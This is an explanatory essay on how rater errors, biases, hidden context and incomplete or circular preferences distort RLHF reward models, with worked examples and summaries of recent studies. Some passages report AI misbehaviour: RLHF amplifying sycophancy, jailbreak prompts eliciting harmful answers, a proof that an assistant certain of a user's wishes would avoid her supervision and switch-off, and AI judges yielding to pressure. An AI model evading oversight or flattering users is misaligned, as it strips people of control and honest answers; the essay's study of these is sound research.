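Purely random error does the least damage. Suppose a rater's true scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but slips of the mouse reverse 10% of her choices. The data then have her picking A over C 80% of the time instead of 88%. The fitted scores are still in the right order, but about 0.74 apart instead of 1. With enough data, the order would stay correct at any rate of random reversals below 50%.

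A reward model's scores can contradict some of the human choices it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model trained partly on Anthropic's dialogue data. In 26% of pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. Many of these pairs seem to have been ambiguous or mislabelled. When the model's scores contradicted the human's choice both before and after training on this dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time, compared with 86% when the scores matched the human's choice both times.

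Errors do more harm when they are much more common on some pairs than on others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A is the best answer and C the worst, but A's advantages are hard to notice. Raters might pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. Most choices in every pair favour the better answer, yet B gets the highest score (1.11, against 0.98 for A and 0 for C), because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. Without C in the data, A would come first. Collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't help, because a near-even split can mean either that two answers are close in value or that raters can't see a large difference between them.

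A systematic bias can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Suppose A is worth one point more than B, but B is longer, and the rater's bias toward long answers adds 1.5 points to B. She will pick B 62% of the time, and the model will score B half a point higher than A. More data from her will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

If the answers appear in random order, a bias towards whichever comes first has the same effect as random error: it shrinks the fitted gap between them. Suppose A is again worth one point more, and appearing first adds a point. The rater picks A 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 69% overall, so the fitted gap is 0.8 points instead of 1. If the developer always showed B first, the model would score the answers as equal.

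It is harder to show why a real reward model scores some text higher. Revel and colleagues estimated that their model gave eloquent text 0.81 points more than similar text that wasn't eloquent. Style could have swayed the raters whose choices trained it. But an earlier version of the model, which hadn't been trained on Anthropic's data, gave eloquent text 1.40 points more, so the choices of the raters in that data can't be the only source.

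A small bias in the scores can have a large effect once a developer trains a chatbot on them. In the standard theory, training multiplies the original chance of each answer by exp(β × score), where β measures how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs. If a chatbot originally agrees half the time, and raters' bias makes agreeing score half a point higher than disagreeing, it will agree 62% of the time when β is 1 and 99% when β is 10. The authors found that reward models often did favour agreement, and that optimising their scores then changed how often a chatbot agreed.

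### Hidden context

The rater who wanted a full account of the risks in the morning, but wanted kindness after reading a frightened patient's message, made neither kind of error. Her priorities changed, but the reward model's input contains only the question and the answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the model's input. It can be her mood, her identity, or the instructions she was following.

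They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit combines choices from different contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. This rule comes with the fitting method, usually without developers choosing it, and it can give results they wouldn't want.

The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of value from seeing the information and 20% gain ten. Showing it is worth 1.2 points per user on average, but the model gives it a lower score because 80% of choices go against it and the choices don't record how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always correctly rank options by average value from comparisons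 alone. A Bradley–Terry fit does recover the ranking in the special case where context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

More recent work reaches similar conclusions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that even unlimited data from raters with different preferences leads to the Borda ranking instead of the ranking by average value. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) similarly criticizes fitting a single model to all users because this treats their differences as noise around a shared ranking.

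Halpern and colleagues add that Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may make chatbots bland. Its scores also depend on which answers are in the data, as C's effect on A and B showed, so adding several paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of the others. Some developers first replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. That amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

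In principle, a fitted reward model can show that raters are divided, because a 60/40 split should produce a small gap in scores. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models often strongly favour one answer even when raters disagree, and fail to distinguish a split judgment from a unanimous one. This may be partly because many datasets record only one choice per pair, so the split is missing from the training data.

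Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden instructions. In Anthropic's dialogue data, raters judged some pairs of answers by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, without labeling which instruction applied to each pair. They then tested the models on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

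| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time, although the raters judging harmlessness had been told to avoid such answers. A developer who wants both qualities has to accept some compromise, but here the mixture of data determined what that compromise was.

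The same theorem applies to one person whose priorities change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model can learn the effects of a rater's temporary state, and training can then amplify them. If the rater made most of her comparisons after messages from frightened patients, the model would learn to give kindness more weight than she usually does.

### What happens to a circle?

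Jim's adviser always picked the meeting place nearest to her classroom that day. She chose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Each place wins half its comparisons on average, so the fitted model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of her choosing either place in any pair, even though she had a clear favourite every day.

Someone with a truly circular preference who made the same three choices every time would also produce equal scores. So would someone who found the places equally good, or who couldn't compare them and picked at random. Training a chatbot on equal scores doesn't change how often it gives each answer, so one that mostly gave answer A before training would still mostly give it afterwards, for reasons unrelated to the rater.

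Less balanced circles produce a ranking that contradicts some of the choices. Suppose a rater picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 70%, and C over A 60%. The average win rates are 65% for A, 45% for C and 40% for B, so the model ranks them in that order. It predicts that she will pick C over B 53% of the time, but she does so only 30% of the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes this as a pull towards the best transitive approximation.

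Xing looked for circular patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Circular patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average (p = 0.008), so no single set of scores could fully explain the votes.

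But a single score per model predicted the votes almost as well as the recorded win rates did, falling short by about 0.003 bits per vote, some of which was noise. The evidence also weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The votes came from many people asking different questions, so they don't show that any individual had circular preferences. They suggest that circles do little harm to an overall ranking of AI models, but they are weaker evidence about rankings of answers to a single question.

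### A ranking from a missing preference

The damage is easier to see when a preference is incomplete. Suppose a rater can't weigh a full medical answer, A, against a kind one, B. A+ is A with the misspelt name of a drug corrected. She picks A+ over A 95% of the time, but splits evenly between A and B, and between A+ and B. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern.

If she compares all three pairs equally often, A+ wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average, B wins 50% and A wins 27.5%. The scores that reproduce those averages are about +0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

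| Choice | How often she makes it | Prediction with equal numbers of comparisons | Prediction with ten times as many comparisons of A+ and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% | 92% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% | 78% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% | 78% |

The fitted model understates her one clear preference and shows two she doesn't have. Unlimited data wouldn't fix this, because no three scores can match all three rates.

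In the last column, the developer collects ten times as many comparisons between A+ and A. The model then gets that pair nearly right but exaggerates the other two preferences further. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that when no set of scores matches the data, the fit finds the closest match, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The size of the invented preference therefore depends partly on how often the developer samples each pair.

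Suppose the developer trains a chatbot on the scores from equal numbers of comparisons, and the original model gives each of the three answers a third of the time. With light optimisation (β = 1), the chatbot will give A+ 56% of the time, B 29% and A 15%. With β at 10, it will give A+ 99.9% of the time. If the original model could write only A and B, the same training would make it give B 99.9% of the time, so adding A+, which corrects one misspelt word in A, would switch the chatbot from almost always being kind to almost always being thorough.

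The rater might not object to any of these answers, since she doesn't think A+ is worse than B. But kind answers would almost disappear even though she never preferred full ones. A real reward model scores an answer based on its text instead of storing a separate number for each answer, so it could also apply the invented preference to other medical questions.

### When forced choices look like mistakes

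Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that having to choose can make a rational person look error-prone. They consider someone who judges options by two utility functions and can't compare two options when the functions rank them differently. If she has to choose anyway, she combines the functions using a weight that varies slightly from one choice to the next.

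For example, suppose A beats B by three points on fullness but loses by two on kindness. The rater will pick A whenever she gives fullness a weight above 0.4. If her weight averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will pick A about 69% of the time. An observer who assumes she has a single score for each answer will treat the other 31% of her choices as mistakes. But she would pick A every time if it were better on both qualities. Her apparent mistakes occur only when the qualities conflict, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes the same kind of error for every pair.

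Benavoli and colleagues then consider an AI assistant that tries to do what the person wants. It can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let her decide, in which case she can switch it off. If it is certain what she wants and believes that she makes mistakes, letting her decide is never its best option, because she might choose wrongly. So a rational person's forced choices could lead such an assistant to avoid her supervision. This problem goes away if she can say that two options are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current way of aligning AI is "flawed from the start".

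That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The assistant avoids supervision only if it has no doubt about what the person wants, and the paper recommends building assistants that represent their uncertainty. The person in the proof also has an average weight that she intends to use. One could say that this weight gives her a complete ranking, which she applies inconsistently. On that view, treating her choices as noisy is roughly right. The paper notes that other ways of resolving a forced choice also make people look error-prone. The concern is more serious for someone with no intended weight, because she has no true ranking that her choices could get wrong.

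### Reversing the labels on purpose

Wu tested how much inconsistency a reward model can tolerate by randomly reversing the recorded choice in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. He then trained two language models as reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 unchanged pairs.

Wu measured the average margin by which each model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. He estimated that reversing 16% of the labels halved this margin for the smaller model, while the larger model's margin halved at 33%. For small gaps in scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the margin halves when about 25% of the labels are reversed.

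Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, barely changed until the corruption was severe.

| Training labels reversed | Fall in the smaller model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

One would expect this from random error, which shrinks the gaps but mostly preserves the order. But the drop in accuracy understates how much the rankings changed. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, yet its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point because most of the changes cancelled out.

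Wu also found that reversing labels had a larger effect when the pairs were close. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal and changed the smaller model's ranking of 40% of test pairs, almost as many as reversing half the labels at random (44%). Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed its ranking of 23%. Wu considers this especially worrying because raters are probably least reliable on close pairs.

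This result is surprising because the simple theory predicts the opposite. Reversing the labels on a pair that splits 55/45 changes the data only slightly, but reversing them on a pair that splits 95/5 teaches the model something badly wrong. Wu suggests that reward models learn most from close pairs, but a reversed label on an easy pair should also strongly mislead the model. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before developers rely on the result.

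To test whether a weaker signal would lead to worse answers, Wu had another language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected its highest-scoring answer from samples of up to 64, a method called best-of-N, and the model trained on the original labels then scored the selections. When that model also made the selections, the score improved by 0.335. The improvement shrank as corruption increased and disappeared when half the labels were reversed. Every corrupted model's own scores for its selections kept rising as the samples grew, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have seen steady progress.

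Parts of this result were inevitable, because reversing half the labels at random removes all their information, and the highest score in a larger sample will be higher on average even if the scores are meaningless. The judge was also one of the reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have found the answers worse. The original data already contained noise, which Wu puts at 10–15%, so the percentages understate the total error.

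Random reversals imitate slips well. They only roughly imitate raters who guess when they can't compare two answers, because those guesses fall mainly on pairs that involve a trade-off. They poorly imitate a systematic bias or a change of context. If raters consistently favour long answers, the test pairs will contain the same bias as the training pairs, and a reward model that learns the bias will become more accurate on the test pairs.

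## What should be done when the method of asking is at fault?

A developer who wants to correct for raters' biases and slips has to know which of their choices were mistakes, and can't learn this from the choices alone.

### Why behaviour can't identify a mistake

Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two answers. She may want long answers and choose accurately, want short answers and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference and pick the longer answer out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choice in every comparison, so collecting more choices won't show which is true. Yet a chatbot that served her would give long answers if the first were true and short ones if the second were.

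*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given.

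The paper's more surprising result is that favoring simpler explanations of the rater's choices doesn't help find the right one, where an explanation is simpler if a shorter computer program can produce it. Any explanation can be changed by reversing all her values and having the planner aim for the worst result instead of the best. This barely lengthens the program, so "she wants short answers and always errs" is about as simple as "she wants long answers and never errs". Explanations in which she wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what she does, are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a believable explanation is longer because it has to state the size of every bias, but they offer this as a conjecture.

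*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, contrasts preferences with physics. Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice, but the difference between two explanations of a person's choices matters to anyone who intends to act on her values.

Watching the rater in more situations helps only if the researcher already knows how her values lead to her behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work that made an assumption about this link and used data from several environments to narrow down a reward function. Without such an assumption, the three explanations of the rater fit her behaviour equally well in every environment.

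To break the tie, someone has to assume what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and people make them about one another all the time. For example, most people would assume that a rater doesn't care which answer appears on the left. Under that assumption, if she changes her choice when the answers trade places, at least one of her choices was a mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests the broader assumption that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, which would rule out someone who reliably did the opposite of what she wanted.

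Evidence about how a person decides can help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but if an observer could see that her decision depended only on the cards, the first would be much more likely. Asking a rater for her reasons is a crude way to get this kind of evidence, and the answers can be unreliable, since some of Wu's participants gave reasons for choices they had never made.

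### Repeating, swapping and rewording questions

The cheapest remedy is to ask some questions twice. If a rater judges 1,000 pairs of answers, repeating one pair in 20 adds only 50 comparisons. Suppose she gives the same answer on 37 of the 50 repeats, or 74%. By Birnbaum's method, her error rate e then satisfies

2e(1 − e) = 0.26

This gives an error rate of about 15%. The equation has a second solution, 85%, because a rater who picked the answer she liked less 85% of the time would repeat herself just as often. Choosing 15% assumes that people usually pick the answer they prefer.

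The estimate is rough. With 50 repeats, her true rate of agreement with herself could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 86%, which puts her error rate between about 8% and 26%. The calculation also assumes that she has a preference in every pair, that it doesn't change between the two occasions, and that she doesn't remember her first answer. The estimate will be too low if she does remember her first answer, or if her mistakes fall mainly on hard pairs. For example, a rater who errs on 30% of the harder half and never on the easier half has an average error rate of 15%, but the formula gives 12%.

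Reversing the order of the answers can reveal a position bias, but the agreement rate is a poor measure of it. Suppose a rater errs 5% of the time when the better answer comes first and 25% when it comes second. She will agree with herself on 76.5% of repeats in the same order and 72.5% of repeats in the opposite order, a gap too small to detect with 50 repeats. Counting how often she picks the first answer works better. If the better answer comes first half the time, she will pick the first answer in 60% of comparisons, which can't be due to chance over 1,000 comparisons.

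Rewording a question tests whether a respondent is reacting to its meaning or its wording. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording. Researchers also need to repeat some questions exactly, for comparison. As a further check, Qiu and colleagues included pairs of identical answers, which an attentive rater should recognize as the same.

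Developers can also check a rater by having an expert judge some of the same pairs of responses. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), having the rater judge the same pairs twice is a better way to measure her quality over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on data where people's choices split almost evenly. An expert may disagree with her simply because they want different things. The paper assumes that a committed rater seldom changes her choice, and it considers basing raters' pay on how often they agree with themselves. That would be risky, because a rater who always picked the longer response would agree with herself every time and earn the full amount.

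Ghafouri and colleagues concede that checking everything would be expensive, and they recommend small sets of repeated questions. Nobody yet knows how many repeats it takes to improve the data noticeably.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

A developer who knows how accurate each rater is can weight their answers accordingly. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time pick A, and a third who is right 90% of the time picks B. If their errors are independent, the two votes for A give odds of 2.25 to 1 in its favour, while the one vote for B gives odds of 9 to 1. B is then 80% likely to be the better answer, even though most of the raters picked A.

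*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's accuracy from the votes themselves, using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method estimates the true preference for each pair, measures how well each rater matches those estimates, uses the results to improve the estimates, and repeats until they settle. The paper then discards pairs that look like ties and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The differences in weight are modest. With the scaling constant set to 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

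The researchers trained two chatbots, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on two datasets using three training methods. Scores on standard benchmarks rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, often by only a point or two. In one case, a chatbot's length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Removing the comparisons that raters had marked as low-confidence raised it only to 36.1%, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from dropping doubtful answers.

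Some of the improvement may not come from knowing which raters are reliable, either. One dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed labels as one rater's, all the second-listed labels as another's, and so on. The method still helped. They argue that these positions differ systematically, but the improvement could also come from discarding more close pairs, since the share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% to 32%.

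The method's definition of reliability is also a problem, because it assumes one true preference for each pair and judges a rater by how well she matches an estimate based on everyone's votes. A rater who consistently prefers kind medical answers will look unreliable in a pool that prefers full ones. Asking the same questions again would distinguish her from a careless rater, because she would repeat her answers. A low score can also reflect a lack of evidence. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores in the other dataset belonged mainly to people who had judged very few pairs.

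### Removing inconsistent raters

Removing inconsistent raters is simpler, but it can change whose values the reward model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the less consistent raters in their data were also more lenient, and that removing them would flip the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters think a prompt is acceptable and 40 think it is harmful. A developer removes everyone who fails a consistency test, including 30 of the lenient raters but only four of the strict ones. The remaining raters judge the prompt harmful by 36 to 30, although nobody has changed their mind. Removing the 34 raters reverses the majority even if they all failed through carelessness.

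A developer who has estimated the error rate can correct the total without removing anyone. If raters err 15% of the time and 64% of their answers call a prompt acceptable, the true share x satisfies

0.85x + 0.15(1 − x) = 0.64

so 70% of them really find it acceptable. This assumes that lenient and strict raters make mistakes equally often. If they don't, each group needs its own error rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend treating inconsistent answers according to their cause. They would exclude or down-weight an answer from someone with no opinion, redesign a question that leads people to construct their preferences, and fix an interface that confuses people. They say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters in this way produces better reward models.

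### Stating the context

A rater who wants a full answer for one patient and a kind answer for another hasn't made a mistake, so removing her ratings would discard real preferences. The developer can instead specify which patient each answer is for, both in her instructions and in the reward model's input.

Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that many comparisons of AI answers call for judgments that aren't basic. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They therefore split the task into two steps, first identifying the context and then scoring the answers for that context.

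A preference model's total error is provably at most the sum of the error it would make in the right context and the change in its prediction caused by guessing the wrong context. Suppose a frightened patient would value the kind answer two points above the full one. If told about the patient, the model predicts a lead of 1.5 points, an error of 0.5. Without that information, it wrongly guesses that the user is a doctor and predicts that the full answer leads by one point. The wrong guess moves the prediction by 2.5 points, so the total error is three points. One sentence about the user would remove most of this error, while more comparisons of the answers would help little.

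To test whether models use such information, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo generate over 20,000 examples in which each pair of answers appears with two contexts that lead to opposite preferences. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion favours nutritional facts and the other favours effects on the food industry. Existing models benefited from the context but sometimes gave it too little weight. After training on these examples, a model with 7 billion parameters predicted preferences in context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B. In other tests, 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful profile of a user.

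These examples are easier than real ratings because the researchers designed the context to settle each comparison. In the extreme case, the context could be "the preferred answer is B", which would make predicting the preference trivial and leave only the difficulty of finding the context. Real ratings are also harder because raters may not know what swayed them.

Raters' preferences depend partly on what they believe about the AI system, which developers could easily overlook. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns from her choice but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge. In an experiment, the researchers changed people's preferences by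 changing what they believed about the system's abilities. So developers who ask what an AI system should do may also need to tell raters how well the system can do it.

### Training the raters to fit the model

All of these remedies adapt the data or the reward model to the raters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead try to make raters' answers fit the preference model.

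In one study, participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. A reward model could be based on the assumption that people prefer the clip with more points, or the clip with better decisions. These rules can favour different clips, since a vehicle that collects coins may score more during the clip than one that heads straight for the goal but hasn't yet arrived. The researchers tried to steer participants towards each rule.

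| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer to the points rule? | Closer to the decisions rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's result under the rule | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes | Slightly, perhaps by chance |

The first change is impractical for real rating work because it requires knowing the correct scores in advance. Teaching people a rule takes effort, and those who had learned the decisions rule reported more trouble staying focused when they moved to a new game. Rewording the question takes almost no extra effort. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

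Rewording the question can also go wrong. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to direct attention to where the vehicle ended up. The only statistically significant shift was an unintended one, towards the decisions rule.

Such changes may improve measurement, or they may only make people's answers agree with the model. The researchers could check which, because they had taught everyone how the game awards points and so knew what a reward model should recover. In most cases, reward models trained on answers collected with these changes led to near-perfect play more often. But a closer fit to the model does not prove that the measurement is better. When people learned the points rule and stayed in the same game, their answers fitted the rule much better, yet the resulting reward model did worse than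 one trained on answers from people who had not been taught the rule.

For chatbots, nobody has a correct scoring system to check raters' answers against. If a developer taught raters to count the risks in a medical answer, the raters would be as consistent and as misleading as the one who misread "helpful". The reworded questions are also about different things. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing, even though buying the ticket was a poor decision. They suggest collecting judgments of both outcomes and decisions, which seems wiser than training people to give only one kind.

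### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough that a developer can repeat every question, but they contradict themselves too. Wu tested fifteen AI models on a version of his swapped-answer experiment. Each model picked the better of two answers and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model that it had picked the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

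The models could still read their own explanations, which made the falsehood easy to spot. When Wu had them give only a choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to accepting 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly worse at catching them, one became better, and six caught nearly all of them either way. This suggests that some models had been checking their explanations rather than judging the answers again.

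Wu also correctly told each model what it had chosen, then pressed it to change its mind. The 13 models with usable results gave way at a median rate of 91%. That is a serious weakness in a judge that has to defend its verdicts in conversation, but most AI judges only return a verdict. The fifteen models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

AI judges also choose in circles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circular choices among long-form answers to questions in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random error could produce all of these. If a judge has a settled ranking of three answers and errs at random on each pair with probability e, it will choose in a circle with probability e(1 − e), so error rates of about 5%, 14% and 19% would produce the observed results.

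Some studies count more than circular preferences as inconsistent. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts a violation when a judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but not A and C. A judge that overlooks small differences will do this whenever two of them add up to a noticeable one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties drive 85–90% of transitivity violations, and that more capable judges aren't always more consistent. It also reports that AI judges contradict themselves mostly on close pairs, where people disagree as well, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites similar evidence. Penalizing every such inconsistency might produce a judge whose answers no longer show its uncertainty.

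The remedies for human raters apply to LLM judges too. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) puts each pair to a judge three times, which helps to distinguish a stable circle of preferences from one that arose by chance. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several judges and estimates how reliable each one is. But if all the judges favour long answers, they will confirm one another's bias, as human raters would.

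### What are raters for?

Whether a rater's self-contradiction counts as an error depends on why the developer is asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, providing evidence about something, and having the authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne mainly discusses raters who disagree with one another, but the roles matter just as much when a rater contradicts herself.

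If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, their answers should match what the designers would have said. When the designers have a definite view, one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, and the designers can correct it. OpenAI used raters this way for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

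How to treat an inconsistent rater depends on what her answers are evidence of. If she calls a drug dose safe on Monday and unsafe on Thursday, she was wrong once, and her other judgments about doses deserve less weight. But suppose she is part of a representative sample that a hospital is using to learn how the public feels about blunt answers. If she goes back and forth because she is torn, many other people may be torn too, and removing her would make public opinion look firmer than it is.

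Raters with authority are like a small legislature, chosen to represent the people the system will affect. A rater who answers differently the second time may have changed her mind, which she is entitled to do, and her later answer should normally stand. Excluding her for inconsistency would deny her the say she was chosen to have. If she might have pressed the wrong button, the developer should ask her which answer she meant instead of inferring it from the other raters' answers.

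An AI judge can apply principles that its designers wrote, or supply evidence about how people use a word such as "harmful". But because the judge represents nobody, it is harder to see how it could have authority. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group chooses the principles and a model only applies them.

Unclear instructions can also cause contradictions. OpenAI told its raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could judge this by company policy, her own opinion or her community's standards. If she uses one standard in the morning and another in the afternoon, her answers may conflict even though she judged carefully both times.

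Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing what role the raters should play for each. A hospital could have pharmacists check whether its chatbot gives the right doses, and remove any pharmacists who keep contradicting themselves. It could ask a representative sample of patients which replies sound kind, and keep the ratings of patients who waver. Its own doctors could decide when the chatbot should suggest a second opinion, and correct any rater who departs from their policy.

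## What should be done when the values are incomplete or circular?

A rater who can't rank a complete medical answer against a kind one hasn't made a mistake. Correcting her choices would invent a ranking she doesn't have. The same may be true of someone who consistently prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To represent such people accurately, a developer has to offer them other ways to answer, or learn something other than a single score for each option.

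### Letting raters answer "incomparable"

Drago and colleagues let a rater label the first of two options as better than, worse than, equal to, or incomparable with the second. Their model learns several scores for each option, one for each quality that matters, as in a multi-utility representation.

Suppose the qualities are fullness and kindness, and answer A leads answer B by f points on fullness and k points on kindness. The model gives each label a strength:

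- better: (f + k) / 2
- worse: −(f + k) / 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ × (the gap between f and k) / √2 + β

The probability that the rater chooses a label is the exponential of that label's strength, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all four labels. α and β control how readily she answers "equal" and "incomparable", respectively, and γ controls how strongly a conflict between the qualities pushes her towards "incomparable". The table uses α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1.

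| A's lead on fullness and kindness | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| 2 and 2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 8 and 1 | 39% | 0% | 1% | 61% |

The first three rows are sensible, but the last is not. A is ahead on both qualities, yet the model treats the uneven leads as a conflict. Drago and colleagues show that with two qualities, keeping γ below about 0.71 prevents this. At γ = 0.5, the chance of "better" in the last row rises to 87%, but the chance of "incomparable" in the first row falls to 53%. With four or more qualities, no value of γ is guaranteed to avoid the problem and still give sensible labels when the leads are very large.

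The model is also harder to fit than the Bradley–Terry model. A fitting program adjusts the scores step by step to make the recorded labels more probable. If the problem is convex, a program that keeps improving the fit will reach the best one. Convexity requires that a label's penalty halfway between two sets of leads be no higher than the average of its penalties at the two ends. But "incomparable" is 82% likely when the leads are 2 and −2 or −2 and 2, and only 22% likely at the halfway point, 0 and 0, so its penalty is highest in the middle. Drago and colleagues prove that every model with sensible labels at the extremes has this problem when there are two or more qualities.

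As a result, the program can get stuck at a poor fit, and more data may not fix it. The paper gives a procedure that finds the best fit for two qualities, when one exists, but no efficient procedure is known for three. This may matter little in practice for chatbots, because their reward models are large neural networks, which are already non-convex to fit.

The developer must also know in advance how many qualities there are. If there are two, the developer can work out the scores for each quality from the labels, but not which quality is which or how large the conflicts between them are. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores predict the same labels. Drago and colleagues illustrate the model in a small simulated grid world, so it is unclear how well it would describe people reading medical answers.

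### Keeping every option that nothing beats

When no single score ranks the options, a system can still discard some of them. Suppose four medical answers have these scores.

| Answer | Fullness | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| A+ | 9 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 6 |

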